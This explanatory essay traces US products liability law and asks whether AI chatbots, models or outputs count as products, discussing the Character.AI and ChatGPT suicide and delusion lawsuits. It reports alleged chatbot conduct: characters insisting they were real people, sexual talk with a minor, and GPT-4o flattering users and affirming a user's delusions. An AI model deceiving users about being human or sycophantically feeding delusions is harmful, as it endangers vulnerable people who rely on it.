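# Products Liability Law and Whether AI Models Count as Products

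## What a products liability claim has to prove

Products liability law holds companies that make or sell defective goods responsible for the injuries those goods cause. In the United States it is mostly state law, and judges developed most of it during the twentieth century in cases about bottles, power tools and cars. People who believe that an AI chatbot harmed them or a relative are now suing under this law. Their claims depend first on whether an AI model, or the app built on it, is a "product." If it is, they must prove the same things as any other products liability plaintiff.

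Products liability belongs to tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than broken contracts. The plaintiff is the person who sues, asking a court to make the defendant pay for a harm. Ordinarily the plaintiff must prove negligence, meaning that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Under strict liability, the plaintiff can win compensation without proving that anyone was careless, but still has to show that something was wrong with the product.

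### Why courts stopped requiring proof of fault

Before the 1960s an injured consumer had two routes, and both worked badly for mass-produced goods. As SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* recounts, a warranty claim generally required a contract with the defendant, and few people bought directly from the factory. A negligence claim meant finding the careless act somewhere inside a long chain of production. (The essay is a brief for extending products liability to social media, but this part of its history is standard.)

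The argument for holding manufacturers liable without proof of negligence first appeared in the California Supreme Court's *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co* (1944). Gladys Escola, a waitress, was moving bottles from a case to a refrigerator when one exploded and cut deep into her hand. She could not identify anything the bottler had done wrong. The majority let the jury infer negligence from the accident itself, since sound bottles do not ordinarily explode when people handle them carefully. Justice Roger Traynor agreed that she should win but thought the court should stop relying on negligence. He wrote that liability should fall where it will do most to reduce hazards, and that manufacturers can anticipate hazards and guard against them. A manufacturer can also insure against injuries and spread the cost across all its customers, while the same cost may ruin the injured person. That person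 does not know how the factory works and can hardly rebut the company's evidence that it took every precaution. Traynor added that juries could already hold a careful bottler liable by refusing to believe its evidence, and he wanted courts to impose that liability openly.

Nineteen years later, Traynor wrote for a unanimous California Supreme Court in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products, Inc.* (1963). A piece of wood had flown out of a home workshop lathe and struck William Greenman on the forehead. The manufacturer argued that Greenman had given notice of his warranty claim too late. Traynor answered that the manufacturer's liability did not come from a contract. A manufacturer is strictly liable in tort when it markets a product knowing that people will use it without inspecting it for defects, and a defect in the product then injures someone. The purpose was to put the cost of injuries on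 manufacturers instead of on "the injured persons who are powerless to protect themselves."

In 1965 the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, wrote a similar rule into its Restatement (Second) of Torts. A Restatement, which summarizes judge-made law, binds a state's courts only where they adopt it. The vast majority of states quickly adopted this rule, according to CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter of a law school textbook. Under the rule, section 402A, anyone in the business of selling a product who sells it "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous to the user or consumer" is liable for the physical harm it causes. The seller is liable even if it took all possible care and the victim never bought anything from it. The Institute replaced section 402A with the Third Restatement in 1998, but not every state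 has followed the new version. Much of the disagreement between states today is about which version to use and how much of it to adopt.

### The elements

Wording varies from state to state, but a plaintiff generally has to establish five things:

1. The thing that caused the harm was a product.
2. The defendant was in the business of selling or distributing it.
3. It was defective when it left the defendant's hands.
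4. The defect caused the harm.
5. The harm was an injury to a person or damage to property.

The first element, that the item is a product, rarely needed argument when the item was a truck. It does for software, because the Third Restatement's definition of a product starts from tangible goods. The second element, that the defendant is a commercial seller, covers distributors and retailers as well as manufacturers, as the California Supreme Court's *Soule v. General Motors Corp* (1994) confirms. A person who sells an old mower to a neighbor is not liable.

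*Soule* is also a good illustration of causation. Another car hit Terri Soule's Camaro near the left front wheel. The wheel broke loose and crushed the floor upward, and both her ankles were fractured. She blamed a weak weld and a poor bracket design. General Motors replied that a crash of that force would have broken her ankles in any car. The court agreed that this, if true, was a complete defense. A defect is a legal cause only if it was a "substantial factor" in the injury, and it cannot have been one if the same injury would have happened without it. (She kept her $1.65 million all the same, because the trial judge's failure to tell the jury so had probably not changed the verdict.)

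The injured person need not be the buyer or even a user. Section 402A mentions only users and consumers, but courts have also allowed claims by bystanders. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.* (1978), the California Supreme Court referred to designs unsafe to "consumers, users, or bystanders." A pedestrian hit by a car because its brakes were defective can sue the carmaker. For purely financial loss, such as orders lost while a defective machine stands idle, a business must usually rely on its contract with the seller. Most courts take the same view when a product damages only itself.

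At least in California, a products liability plaintiff must prove a defect whether the claim is for negligence or strict liability. In the *Gilead Tenofovir Cases*, patients alleged that a drug company had held back a safer HIV drug to protect sales of the one they were taking, which they conceded was not defective. The California Supreme Court rejected their negligence claim in August 2026 and described a defect as an essential element of any products liability claim. It held only that a manufacturer's duty does not cover a decision to delay a drug that has not yet gone through large-scale trials or won federal approval, and left open whether a manufacturer can owe a wider duty in other circumstances.

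### Three kinds of defect

Courts sort defects into three kinds, and *Barker* has an example of each. In a manufacturing defect, one unit differs from its intended design, like the one soda bottle in ten thousand that explodes. A design defect is a danger built into every unit, such as the lack of rear-view mirrors on an earth-moving machine. A failure to warn is a missing or inadequate warning or instruction about a foreseeable risk, as when a company sold a telescope without adequate instructions for assembling its sun filter.

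What a plaintiff has to prove depends on the type of defect alleged. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma* (2007), which CALI reprints, a Texas jury awarded $215,380 to a man whose nearly new pickup had come apart at the rear axle. He said the axle failure caused his crash, but Ford said the crash broke the axle. The Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial because nobody had asked the jury whether the truck departed from Ford's specifications, as a manufacturing defect claim requires. Without that question, the jurors might have held Ford liable for the truck's design, and Texas requires proof of a safer alternative for a design defect. The court added that a product's failure does not by itself prove a defect.

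Strict liability is strictest for manufacturing defects. The jury compares the unit with the blueprint, and the maker's care is irrelevant. Failure-to-warn claims are close to the other extreme. In California, as *Gilead* restates the rule, the plaintiff must show that the manufacturer knew or had reason to know of the danger, had no reason to think users would recognize it, and did not use reasonable care to warn them. Design defects fall somewhere between the two, and most of the argument has been about them. A jury cannot identify a design defect by comparing the product with its blueprint, because the blueprint contains the same defect.

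### Two tests for a defective design

The California Supreme Court set out two ways to prove a design defect, either of which is enough, in a case brought by Ray Barker. He was filling in as the operator of a high-lift loader on a sloping building site when the load seemed to tip. His coworkers shouted at him to jump, and when he did, falling lumber hit him. His experts said the loader should have had outriggers (arms that brace a machine against the ground), a roll bar and seat belts. The manufacturer's experts answered that the loader was never meant for steep ground, that outriggers would have turned it into a crane, and that a seat belt would have trapped the operator in an emergency.

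Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test (California courts say "risk-benefit"), the jury weighs the danger of the design against what a safer one would have cost. As an inequality, the design is defective if

*C* + *U* < *H*₀ − *H*₁

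where *C* is the added cost of the alternative design, *U* is the usefulness lost by adopting it, *H*₀ is the expected harm from the design as sold, and *H*₁ is the expected harm from the alternative. Expected harm means the chance of an injury multiplied by how bad it would be. Suppose a guard adds $20 to the price of a saw and makes it $5 less useful to its owner. If the guard cuts the lifetime chance of a $100,000 injury from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, it saves $50 of expected harm for $25, and the saw without it is defective. If it cuts the chance only to 1 in 1,250, it saves $20, and the saw passes.

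Juries don't get numbers this exact. *Barker* instead lists factors to consider: the gravity of the danger, its likelihood, and the feasibility, cost, and disadvantages of a safer design. *H*₁ can also include harms that are easy to miss. In an earlier California case about a fuel tank that exploded in a collision, moving the tank might have made other, more common crashes worse.

States differ on who bears the burden of proof when a design's risks are weighed against its benefits. In California the plaintiff need only show that the design caused the injury. The manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks, so it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. The court reasoned, as Traynor had, that the manufacturer is the party that knows what the alternatives were and what they cost. The Third Restatement leaves the burden with the plaintiff, who must identify a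 reasonable alternative design that would have reduced a foreseeable risk and show that leaving it out made the product "not reasonably safe." It also drops consumer expectations as a separate test. CALI notes that the alternative-design requirement has been controversial, and one reason is that in practice the plaintiff often needs an engineer to design a better product than the one the company sold.

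The consumer-expectations test is easier for plaintiffs in one respect. Where it applies, the manufacturer cannot answer with expert evidence about trade-offs. In *Soule*, the California Supreme Court refused General Motors' request to abolish the test, but limited it to cases in which everyday experience tells users how safe the product should be. The test covers a car that explodes while idling at a stoplight, because jurors know without expert help that this should not happen. Jurors must instead weigh risks and benefits when the dispute is over how a wheel bracket should behave in an oblique collision at a disputed speed, since everyday experience does not tell them what to expect.

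A plaintiff who picks the wrong test can lose a case that might have been sound. In *Harcourt v. Tesla, Inc.* (California Court of Appeal, 2026), a two-year-old climbed into a Model X with the key fob inside, put the car into gear and drove it into his pregnant mother. The mother had dropped the risk-benefit test before trial and relied only on the consumer expectations test. The trial judge said she "may be right" that the car was defective, but ended the case before it reached the jury, and the appeal court agreed. The courts reasoned that ordinary drivers have no settled expectations about how a keyless car's several safety systems should respond to a toddler at the controls.

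### How strict "strict" liability is

This inequality is nearly the same as Judge Learned Hand's 1947 test for negligence, under which a person is negligent if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of the harm times its size. Many scholars have concluded that, for designs and warnings, courts brought negligence back under another name. The subtitle of Birnbaum's *Unmasking the Test for Design Defect* traces the law from negligence through strict liability and back to negligence. Powers, in *A Modest Proposal to Abandon Strict Products Liability*, wanted to drop the distinction between strict liability and negligence altogether and thought that few deserving plaintiffs would notice. According to Vargo, in *Caveat Emptor*, the two professors who drafted the Third Restatement openly tried to move design and warning claims to a negligence standard. Vargo objected that the change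 would hurt consumers.

Strict liability for a defective design mostly overlaps with negligence, but some differences remain. The *Barker* court told juries to use hindsight and to judge the product rather than the manufacturer's conduct, so a company that took every reasonable precaution can still lose if its design turns out to have been too dangerous. Hindsight matters most when nobody could have known of the danger at the time of sale, and much less under the Third Restatement, which counts only foreseeable risks. A retailer that had no part in the design can also be strictly liable for it, though a negligence claim against the same retailer would probably fail. California also shifts the burden of proof to the manufacturer, which considerably helps a plaintiff who cannot see inside its engineering department.

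### What it means to survive a motion to dismiss

Many rulings on whether software is a product come at the start of a case, when the defendant files a motion to dismiss (a demurrer in California's state courts). The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida set out the federal standard in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), a mother's suit over her 14-year-old son's suicide after months of talking to chatbot characters. The judge takes the plaintiff's factual allegations as true and draws reasonable inferences in her favor, but does not accept legal conclusions presented as facts. The alleged facts must be enough to make her claim plausible.

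If a plaintiff survives a motion to dismiss, the law may provide a remedy if the allegations are true, but the plaintiff still has to prove them. The plaintiff then gets access to the defendant's documents and witnesses, and has to find evidence of the defect and of causation. A plaintiff who reaches trial can still lose, as Harcourt did.

A judge may let a products claim proceed without deciding whether the thing at issue is a product. In *Neville v. Snap*, a California case that SCOCAblog describes, parents alleged that Snapchat's design had led to the deaths of children who bought fentanyl through it. The judge let the products claims go forward because whether Snapchat is a product was too unsettled to decide on a demurrer. A lawsuit can also continue after its products claims are dismissed. In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, another California judge held that social media platforms are not products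 and dismissed all four products claims. The negligence claim went on, and in March 2026 a jury found Meta and YouTube liable on it. Neither judge's ruling binds other courts, so other California judges can follow either one until an appeal court decides the question.

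## Deciding whether an AI model is a product

Section 402A, the 1965 rule that most states adopted, covers defective products but does not define "product." Its drafters gave examples instead, including a car, a water heater and a chair. Section 19 of the Third Restatement defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption." Other things, such as electricity, count when people distribute and use them in a similar enough way. Services do not count, even when a business sells them.

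Software is hard to place under this definition. Nobody can touch it, but a company may sell millions of identical copies to people who cannot inspect them, which is much the situation Traynor had in mind when he argued for strict liability. The scholars who drafted the Third Restatement suggested borrowing from commercial law, where courts tend to treat mass-market software as goods and software written for one customer as a service. In tort cases, courts have typically viewed software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article from a University of Minnesota law journal. The label matters because someone injured by a bad service usually has to prove negligence. (Software inside a physical product is easier. A car whose brakes fail because of bad code is still a defective car.)

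### Charts, mushrooms and video games

Before software, courts had to decide whether printed information could be a product. In *Aetna Casualty v. Jeppesen* (1981), an insurer blamed a pilots' chart published by Jeppesen for an airliner's crash on its approach to Las Vegas. The chart showed a view from above and a view from the side. They appeared to use the same scale, but one covered fifteen miles and the other three. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, treated the chart as a defective product. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), it upheld Jeppesen's liability for another chart, even though the mistake came from a landing procedure written by the government.

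The same court refused to extend this to an ordinary book in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people had relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe, and both needed liver transplants. The judges thought that strict liability for ideas would make authors and publishers too cautious. They compared a flight chart to a compass, and the mushroom guide to a book about how to use a compass. They added in an aside that software that fails to yield the result it was designed for might be treated like the charts. The remark is not binding because the case did not involve software, but plaintiffs have relied on it ever since. The distinction is awkward because the mushroom hunters were using their book much as a pilot uses a chart.

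In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), the parents of three students shot dead by a classmate at a Kentucky high school sued the makers of video games, a film and websites he had seen. The Sixth Circuit ruled that the ideas these works communicated were not products, at least for strict liability, although the physical container of an idea can be. Strict liability could therefore cover a game cartridge that catches fire, but not a game that gives a boy the idea of shooting people.

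An appeals court has also applied this reasoning to an algorithm. New Jersey judges decided whom to release before trial with the help of a tool that scored each defendant's risk of committing another crime or missing court. June Rodgers sued the foundation that developed the tool after a released man allegedly killed her son. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), the Third Circuit held that the tool was not a product because it was not distributed commercially and because information and recommendations are not like tangible goods. The opinion is nonprecedential and the tool was a simple scoring formula, but the court's reasoning would apply to much of what chatbots produce.

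### The split over apps

A phone app is a working program that also displays words and pictures, so lawyers could compare it with either the chart or the mushroom guide. In *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), a Lyft driver had hit the plaintiff, who blamed the app for distracting the driver. A Florida trial judge ruled that the app was a product because the claim concerned a defect in the app rather than an idea the app expressed.

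A California judge took a different view in *Jacobs v. Meta* (2023), a suit by the sister of a federal security officer whose killers had met on Facebook. The judge found that Facebook, as a platform that connects its users, was "more akin to a service than a product." He did not consider whether its recommendation algorithm or news feed might be a product on its own.

Later that year, a federal judge in California took up that approach while overseeing the many lawsuits that accuse Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube of addicting children. She went through the alleged defects feature by feature, asking whether each was closer to tangible property or to ideas and expression, and declined to decide whether a whole platform is a product. She found parental controls and age checks closer to property, comparing them to the childproof locks on medicine bottles.

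A month earlier, a state judge had reached the opposite result in parallel suits against the same companies, the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023), which later produced the *K.G.M.* verdict. She reasoned that the platforms were not like tangible goods. She also doubted that a jury could weigh the risks and benefits of a design when the necessary functions of a social media site are so hard to define. Chatbot plaintiffs may face the same objection, since people use the same chatbot for homework, coding and companionship.

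### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida issued the first ruling on a chatbot. The ruling was on a motion to dismiss, so the facts here are those that the plaintiff, Megan Garcia, alleged. Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app on which people talk to chatbots that play fictional figures, celebrities or professionals. Its founders had worked on chatbots at Google and left in 2021, after Google declined to release one. The characters stuttered, typed "Uhm," and displayed the moving dots that mean someone is writing. When asked, many insisted that they were real people. Until August 2024, the app was rated for children twelve and over.

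Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer, began using the app in April 2023. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were sexual. He wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without one character, whom he felt he had fallen in love with. He withdrew from his family and quit the basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app blamed social media for his troubles. In February 2024 his parents took his phone away. He found it a few days later, exchanged a few last messages with the character, and killed himself.

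Character Technologies argued that its app was a service. Garcia answered that the app could have some aspects of a service and still be a product. Florida follows section 402A, which does not define "product", so the state's courts look to the purposes of strict liability and to decisions elsewhere. Judge Conway relied mainly on the Lyft case. She also quoted a magistrate judge's 2024 recommendation in a suit about the dating app Grindr. The parties ended that suit before any judge adopted the recommendation.

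She then divided Garcia's complaint in two. Some of it was about content, such as the sexual conversations and the characters' remarks about suicide. The rest was about design, and she named four features:

- The app did not confirm users' ages.
- It had no mechanism for reporting problems.
- The company had programmed the characters to use human mannerisms.
- Users could not exclude indecent content.

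Conway held that Character.AI is a product so far as the claims arise from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app." Conversations with the characters may have harmed Sewell, she wrote, but the alleged design defects made those conversations possible. She allowed Garcia's products claims to go forward, including one for failure to warn.

### The free-speech defense

The defendants also argued that the First Amendment barred the whole suit, because users have a right to receive what the chatbots write. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, as a beer seller once did when she challenged a law against selling beer to young men. But it still had to show that the output was speech. The company compared its characters to those in video games, which the Supreme Court has protected. Conway wanted to know in what way they were alike. The Court had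 protected games because they communicate ideas, and she thought the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" do the same. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI system behind a chatbot.)

Conway drew on a 2024 opinion about content moderation in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether a platform makes an expressive choice of its own when it leaves an AI tool to decide which posts are hateful. Conway concluded that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech at that stage of the case, but she did not rule out the possibility. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* called the decision a "punt."

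Eric Goldman, a professor of internet law at Santa Clara University, thought she was plainly wrong. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he wrote that stringing words together is speech and that the only question is who the speaker was. He suspected that the defendants had avoided that question on purpose. A company that claims a chatbot's words as its own has a stronger free-speech defense, but it may then be liable for them when they are false. In July 2026, for example, Google failed to end a defamation suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by its AI, as Claims Journal reported in *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Defamation law also lets some people sue over an output without calling it a product.

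Whether an AI model is a product is a separate question from whether the First Amendment protects its output, though lawyers often argue the two together. A judge could find that a chatbot's output has no constitutional protection and still hold that words are not products. The First Amendment can also limit what a jury may punish an app's maker for, even if the app is a product.

### Google as a component-part maker

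Garcia sued Google as the maker of a component part, though Google did not make or distribute Character.AI. Under Florida law, a plaintiff can win such a claim by showing either that the part itself was defective and caused the harm, or that its maker substantially participated in building it into the finished product and that this integration made the product defective.

Conway said that Google would not have supplied a part if Character Technologies had merely used technology like the kind Google had made public. But Garcia alleged that the underlying model was first built at Google, that Google had contributed intellectual property, and that the app could not have existed without the specialized chips Google provided through its cloud service. She identified the model's humanlike manner as the defect. Conway found these allegations enough to let the claim proceed. A Google spokesperson,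 quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, said the two companies were "entirely separate" and that Google had not created, designed or managed the app.

Goldman worried that any company supplying a model for other firms' apps could now be strictly liable for whatever those apps do. Such companies might refuse to let outside developers build on their models. His reading is too broad for claims based on integration, which require the supplier to have participated substantially in integrating the model into the app. It is more plausible for claims that the model itself was defective, because a supplier can be liable for a defective component without having helped to integrate it.

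### How much precedent the case sets

The ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* settles little. A federal trial judge's reading of Florida law does not bind other judges, and Florida's own courts have final authority over what that law means. No appeals court reviewed the decision, and no jury heard Garcia's evidence, because Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with her and several other families. Lawyers still cite the ruling constantly. Chambers' practice guide *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes it as confirmation that courts are extending the reasoning of the social media cases to standalone AI systems, which is a broad conclusion to draw from one judge's decision about whether a complaint could go forward.

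### Whether the line between design and content holds

The court in *Meow Media* could fairly easily separate the container from its contents, because people had written the games and the film. A chatbot instead computes its sentences from the user's message and its weights, the numbers that the company set during training. The training that makes a chatbot pleasant to talk to can also make it agree with a user's delusions. If design means whatever the company built, then the chatbot's words result from its design.

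Some items on Conway's own list have this difficulty. A company can add an age check or a reporting button without reading any conversations, but the human mannerisms are words on the screen, and a filter for indecent content has to judge content. Her remark that the defects made the harmful conversations possible is a bigger problem. Taken literally, it covers almost anything a chatbot writes, since no output would be possible without the design. The same reasoning would also have helped the parents in *Meow Media*.

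Goldman calls the distinction "completely nonsensical." He argues that designing an app is a form of expression, and that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it does. He also argued that the First Amendment bars the government from requiring age checks, so an app cannot be defective for lacking one. The Supreme Court weakened this last argument in June 2025, when it upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites verify their visitors' ages. It is still unclear how far that decision applies to an app with mostly innocent uses.

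His other objections show that the line is blurred, but a court can still use it by asking what the plaintiff thinks the company should have changed. In one of the suits against OpenAI, a Lebanese father alleges that ChatGPT fed his 15-year-old son "dark philosophical statements" and romanticized the deaths of ancient Stoics, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). He also alleges that it did not end the conversation when the boy asked whether he should kill himself. A jury could decide that a chatbot should end the conversation at that point without deciding that Stoicism is too dangerous for teenagers. A claim about the philosophy alone looks much more like the mushroom case.

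Google is contesting whether products liability applies to its chatbot, Gemini. Jonathan Gavalas began using Gemini in August 2025. His family says that its tone changed after he started using its voice feature, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*. After his death, his father sued in federal court in California, alleging that Google had put engagement ahead of safety in Gemini's design. On May 15, 2026, Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" are not suitable targets for products liability, as Mealey's reported in *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026).

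The variation in an AI model's outputs gives some support to the argument that it is not a product. Every buyer of a particular lathe gets the same machine, while two Gemini users may never see the same answer, so it is hard to say which answer a jury should compare with a safer one. But the outputs vary because Google designed the system that way, and a great many users share the same model and safeguards at any given time. A plaintiff who challenges the safeguards is therefore challenging something stable. The argument is stronger against a plaintiff whose whole case is one bad answer.

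The plaintiffs replied in June. MLex's *Google can't hide behind First Amendment in suicide case, US plaintiffs argue* (2026) summarizes their position that Gemini's outputs "are not speech at all" and that a product does not gain constitutional protection by mimicking human language. This argument addresses the First Amendment defense but does less to show that the outputs, or the system that generates them, are a product. The court does not seem to have ruled on Google's motion by early December 2026.

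### App, feature, model or output

Part of the confusion is that "the AI" can mean several things. Courts have treated the Lyft and Character.AI apps as products for some claims, but not Facebook. They have disagreed about whether individual features are products. A chatbot may be better described as a feature when a company adds it to something people already use. In a suit filed against Google in November 2026, a 13-year-old girl says she never went looking for Gemini. It appeared one day in Google search on her school laptop, according to *Emma v. Google* (2026), a page by EdTech Law Center, one of the firms representing her.

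No court appears to have decided whether a model is a product apart from any app. *Garcia* came closest, because Conway accepted that a model could be a component part. How a developer supplies its model would probably matter. Some publish the weights as a file that anyone can download. This resembles a sale of goods in that the file is fixed when it leaves the developer's hands, so an expert can examine the same copy later. But many developers give their weights away, and in *Rodgers* the lack of commercial distribution counted against the plaintiff. People who download a model can also retrain it and remove its safeguards, and the developer would then argue that those users caused the defect.

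Other developers keep the model on their own computers and sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's program send text to the model and get text back. This arrangement looks more like a service, since the customer never receives the model. But the developer keeps control of the model and can correct a fault for every customer at once. By Traynor's reasoning, an API provider is therefore a better candidate for liability than someone who published a model file two years ago and cannot recall it.

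A single output is the weakest candidate for product status. Conway excluded ideas and expressions from her holding, and *Winter* and *Meow Media* support that exclusion. The best argument for treating an output as a product is the analogy to flight charts. A nurse who asks an AI system for a drug dose and gives exactly that dose is using the answer as a pilot uses a chart. But Jeppesen sold one chart to many pilots, whereas a chatbot composes its answer for one person, which is closer to professional advice.

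The next important ruling may come from San Francisco, where 33 suits over ChatGPT are before Judge Ethan Schulman. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, and Focal News still described the issue as a central question in the litigation on December 1, 2026. Schulman's decision would not bind other judges, but California's appeals courts could review it and settle the question for the whole state. OpenAI is also asking a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, mainly arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

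## Showing that a model was defective and caused the harm

A plaintiff who persuades a court that a chatbot is a product still has to choose a kind of defect and prove it. The suits against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, mostly allege design defects and failures to warn, and rarely allege manufacturing defects.

### Why manufacturing defects are rare

Copying a file normally reproduces it exactly, so one copy of a model rarely departs from the intended design. Most of the ChatGPT suits concern the model GPT-4o. People who used it on the same day were generally using the same weights, so any defect in those weights would have been present for all of them.

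A plaintiff could try treating each answer as a separate unit of the product. OpenAI publishes a document, the Model Spec, that describes how its models should behave, and a lawyer might call it the blueprint. An answer that encourages suicide would then depart from the design, and the company could not defend itself by showing it had been careful. But a language model generates its words partly by chance, so every copy has the same tendency to go wrong some of the time, which makes the problem one of design. Treating the Model Spec as a blueprint would also penalize companies for writing down ambitious goals, and they would soon write vaguer ones.

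The argument is stronger when a fault in running the model makes its output depart from the design. In August and September 2025, server faults at Anthropic degraded the answers that some users got from its Claude models, and a few answers contained stray Thai or Chinese characters. Other users noticed nothing. If a fault like that changed a drug dose, the patient would have a fairly ordinary manufacturing defect claim.

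### What the ChatGPT plaintiffs say was wrong

On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy joined twelve suits from four California counties in the Superior Court of California, County of San Francisco's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The lawyers who asked for this described eight of the suits. Five are over suicides, and in three the plaintiffs say that ChatGPT gave them delusions. The users were between 16 and 48 years old. All eight suits blame the same features of GPT-4o:

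- It remembered intimate details from earlier conversations.
- Its human mannerisms suggested empathy.
- It was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them.
- It kept prompting users to continue the conversation.
- It was available at any hour, so it could take the place of other people.

This describes a danger, but a plaintiff also needs a safer design to compare it with. Tech Justice Law's *Lines v. OpenAI Foundation*, a later complaint, proposes one. It is not among the twelve, but it was filed by two law firms that brought seven of the eight suits. Michael Lines, who has bipolar disorder, alleges that in early 2025 he came to believe he was Jesus Christ. When he worried that he was in "a crazy delusion," GPT-4o replied that doubt was "part of the journey." He later took an overdose and survived. Lines argues that OpenAI could have made GPT-4o end conversations about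 suicide automatically, as he says it already did for requests that infringed copyright, and that OpenAI could have sent alarming conversations to human reviewers.

He also points out that OpenAI updated ChatGPT in October 2025 to respond better to people in distress. When Lines asked on October 30 to "speak with the I AM," GPT-4o declined to impersonate a divine being. California's state courts let juries in strict liability cases hear about later improvements, under *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974). Federal courts generally do not accept them as proof of a defect, though a judge may admit them if the company denies that a safer design was feasible.

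The comparison with copyright is weaker than it looks. Mistakenly cutting off a user who wants song lyrics does little damage, but cutting off a suicidal user may leave him alone when he most needs help, and any injuries the safeguard causes count against it. A design that stops the role-play and directs the user to a crisis line is easier to defend than one that ends the conversation.

### Weighing one safeguard

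Suppose a chatbot could break off role-play whenever a user seems suicidal. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Each year, the safeguard costs $4 million to run and prevents four serious injuries. If each injury is valued at $10 million, it prevents $40 million of harm a year. But it also raises false alarms. For example, it might interrupt a novelist who is using role-play to write a death scene, causing $5 worth of annoyance and lost use.

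With 2 million false alarms a year, the safeguard costs less than the harm it avoids, so the chatbot without it is defective:

$4 million + (2 million × $5) = $14 million < $40 million

With 10 million false alarms, it costs more, and the chatbot without it is not defective:

$4 million + (10 million × $5) = $54 million > $40 million

The break-even point is 7.2 million false alarms. The chatbot and the injuries are the same in both cases, so the result depends on how well the safeguard can tell a suicidal user from a novelist. It also depends on the $5 cost of each false alarm. At $1 each, the chatbot is defective even with 10 million false alarms.

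### Proving the numbers

Much of a chatbot's behavior comes from training, so changing one behavior can change others, whereas an engineer can add a guard to a saw without altering the rest of it. Retraining a chatbot to challenge delusions may also make it more argumentative about recipes and computer code. It would then be slightly less useful to hundreds of millions of people, and nobody knows how to add up those losses. A separate filter that scans messages and intervenes when they look dangerous is easier to evaluate, so plaintiffs have good reason to propose one as an alternative design.

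The harm is also hard to measure. Tech Justice Law cites OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that, in a given week, 0.15 percent of ChatGPT users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent and 0.07 percent show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million and 560,000 people. (The complaint gives the second number as 800,000, apparently by mistake.) The estimates show that by then OpenAI could estimate how many users showed these signs, but not that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal. Many of these people would have been in crisis anyway, and the risk-utility test counts only the injuries that a safer design would have prevented.

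An expert could run a plaintiff's conversation through the old model many times, with and without the safeguard, and compare how often each version gives a dangerous answer. But the expert needs the version the plaintiff used. The lawyers in the coordinated cases said their clients used the same version of GPT-4o, whereas Lines alleges that OpenAI kept updating it through the first half of 2025.

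Published test scores also need careful reading. Lines cites OpenAI's finding that ChatGPT responded acceptably in only 27 percent of challenging mental health conversations, and infers that GPT-4o was probably failing in the other 73 percent. But OpenAI tested a model released after his overdose, and results on deliberately hard conversations do not measure how often ordinary ones go wrong.

Internal records may be better evidence, because they can show what drawbacks engineers expected a safeguard to have and why the company left it out. Lines alleges that OpenAI's monitoring software scores every message for several kinds of risk and compares the scores with set thresholds. If so, OpenAI could have estimated how many false alarms a given threshold would produce. He also alleges that the company compressed months of safety testing into one week. A rushed launch can support a negligence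 claim and punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct, even though it does not make a model defective.

When the numbers remain uncertain, the burden of proof may decide the case. This helps plaintiffs in California and companies in states that follow the Third Restatement.

### What users expect of a chatbot

A plaintiff can avoid this calculation by relying on the consumer-expectations test. Lines pleads both tests, and argues that a reasonable consumer would not expect a chatbot to encourage delusions during a mental health crisis. Almost everyone would agree, but chatbot plaintiffs could still fail for the same reason as the mother in *Harcourt*, who lost because drivers had no settled expectations about her particular situation.

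Chatbots have been in wide use only since late 2022, and their behavior changes with each update. Users also want different things from them, and many would be annoyed by a fictional character that kept checking on their mental health. Users probably have settled expectations only about extreme cases. Jurors can tell without an expert that a homework helper should not coach a child in suicide, but they may well need expert testimony to decide how a chatbot should respond when a man who used to ask about probiotics spends several weeks asking about scripture.

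### Failure to warn

The defendants in *Garcia* argued that Megan Garcia's warning claim was incomplete because she had not alleged that she monitored her son Sewell's use of technology, used parental controls, or routinely read software warnings. Judge Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida knew of no authority requiring a plaintiff to plead a history of heeding warnings. It was enough for Garcia to allege that she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known of its dangers.

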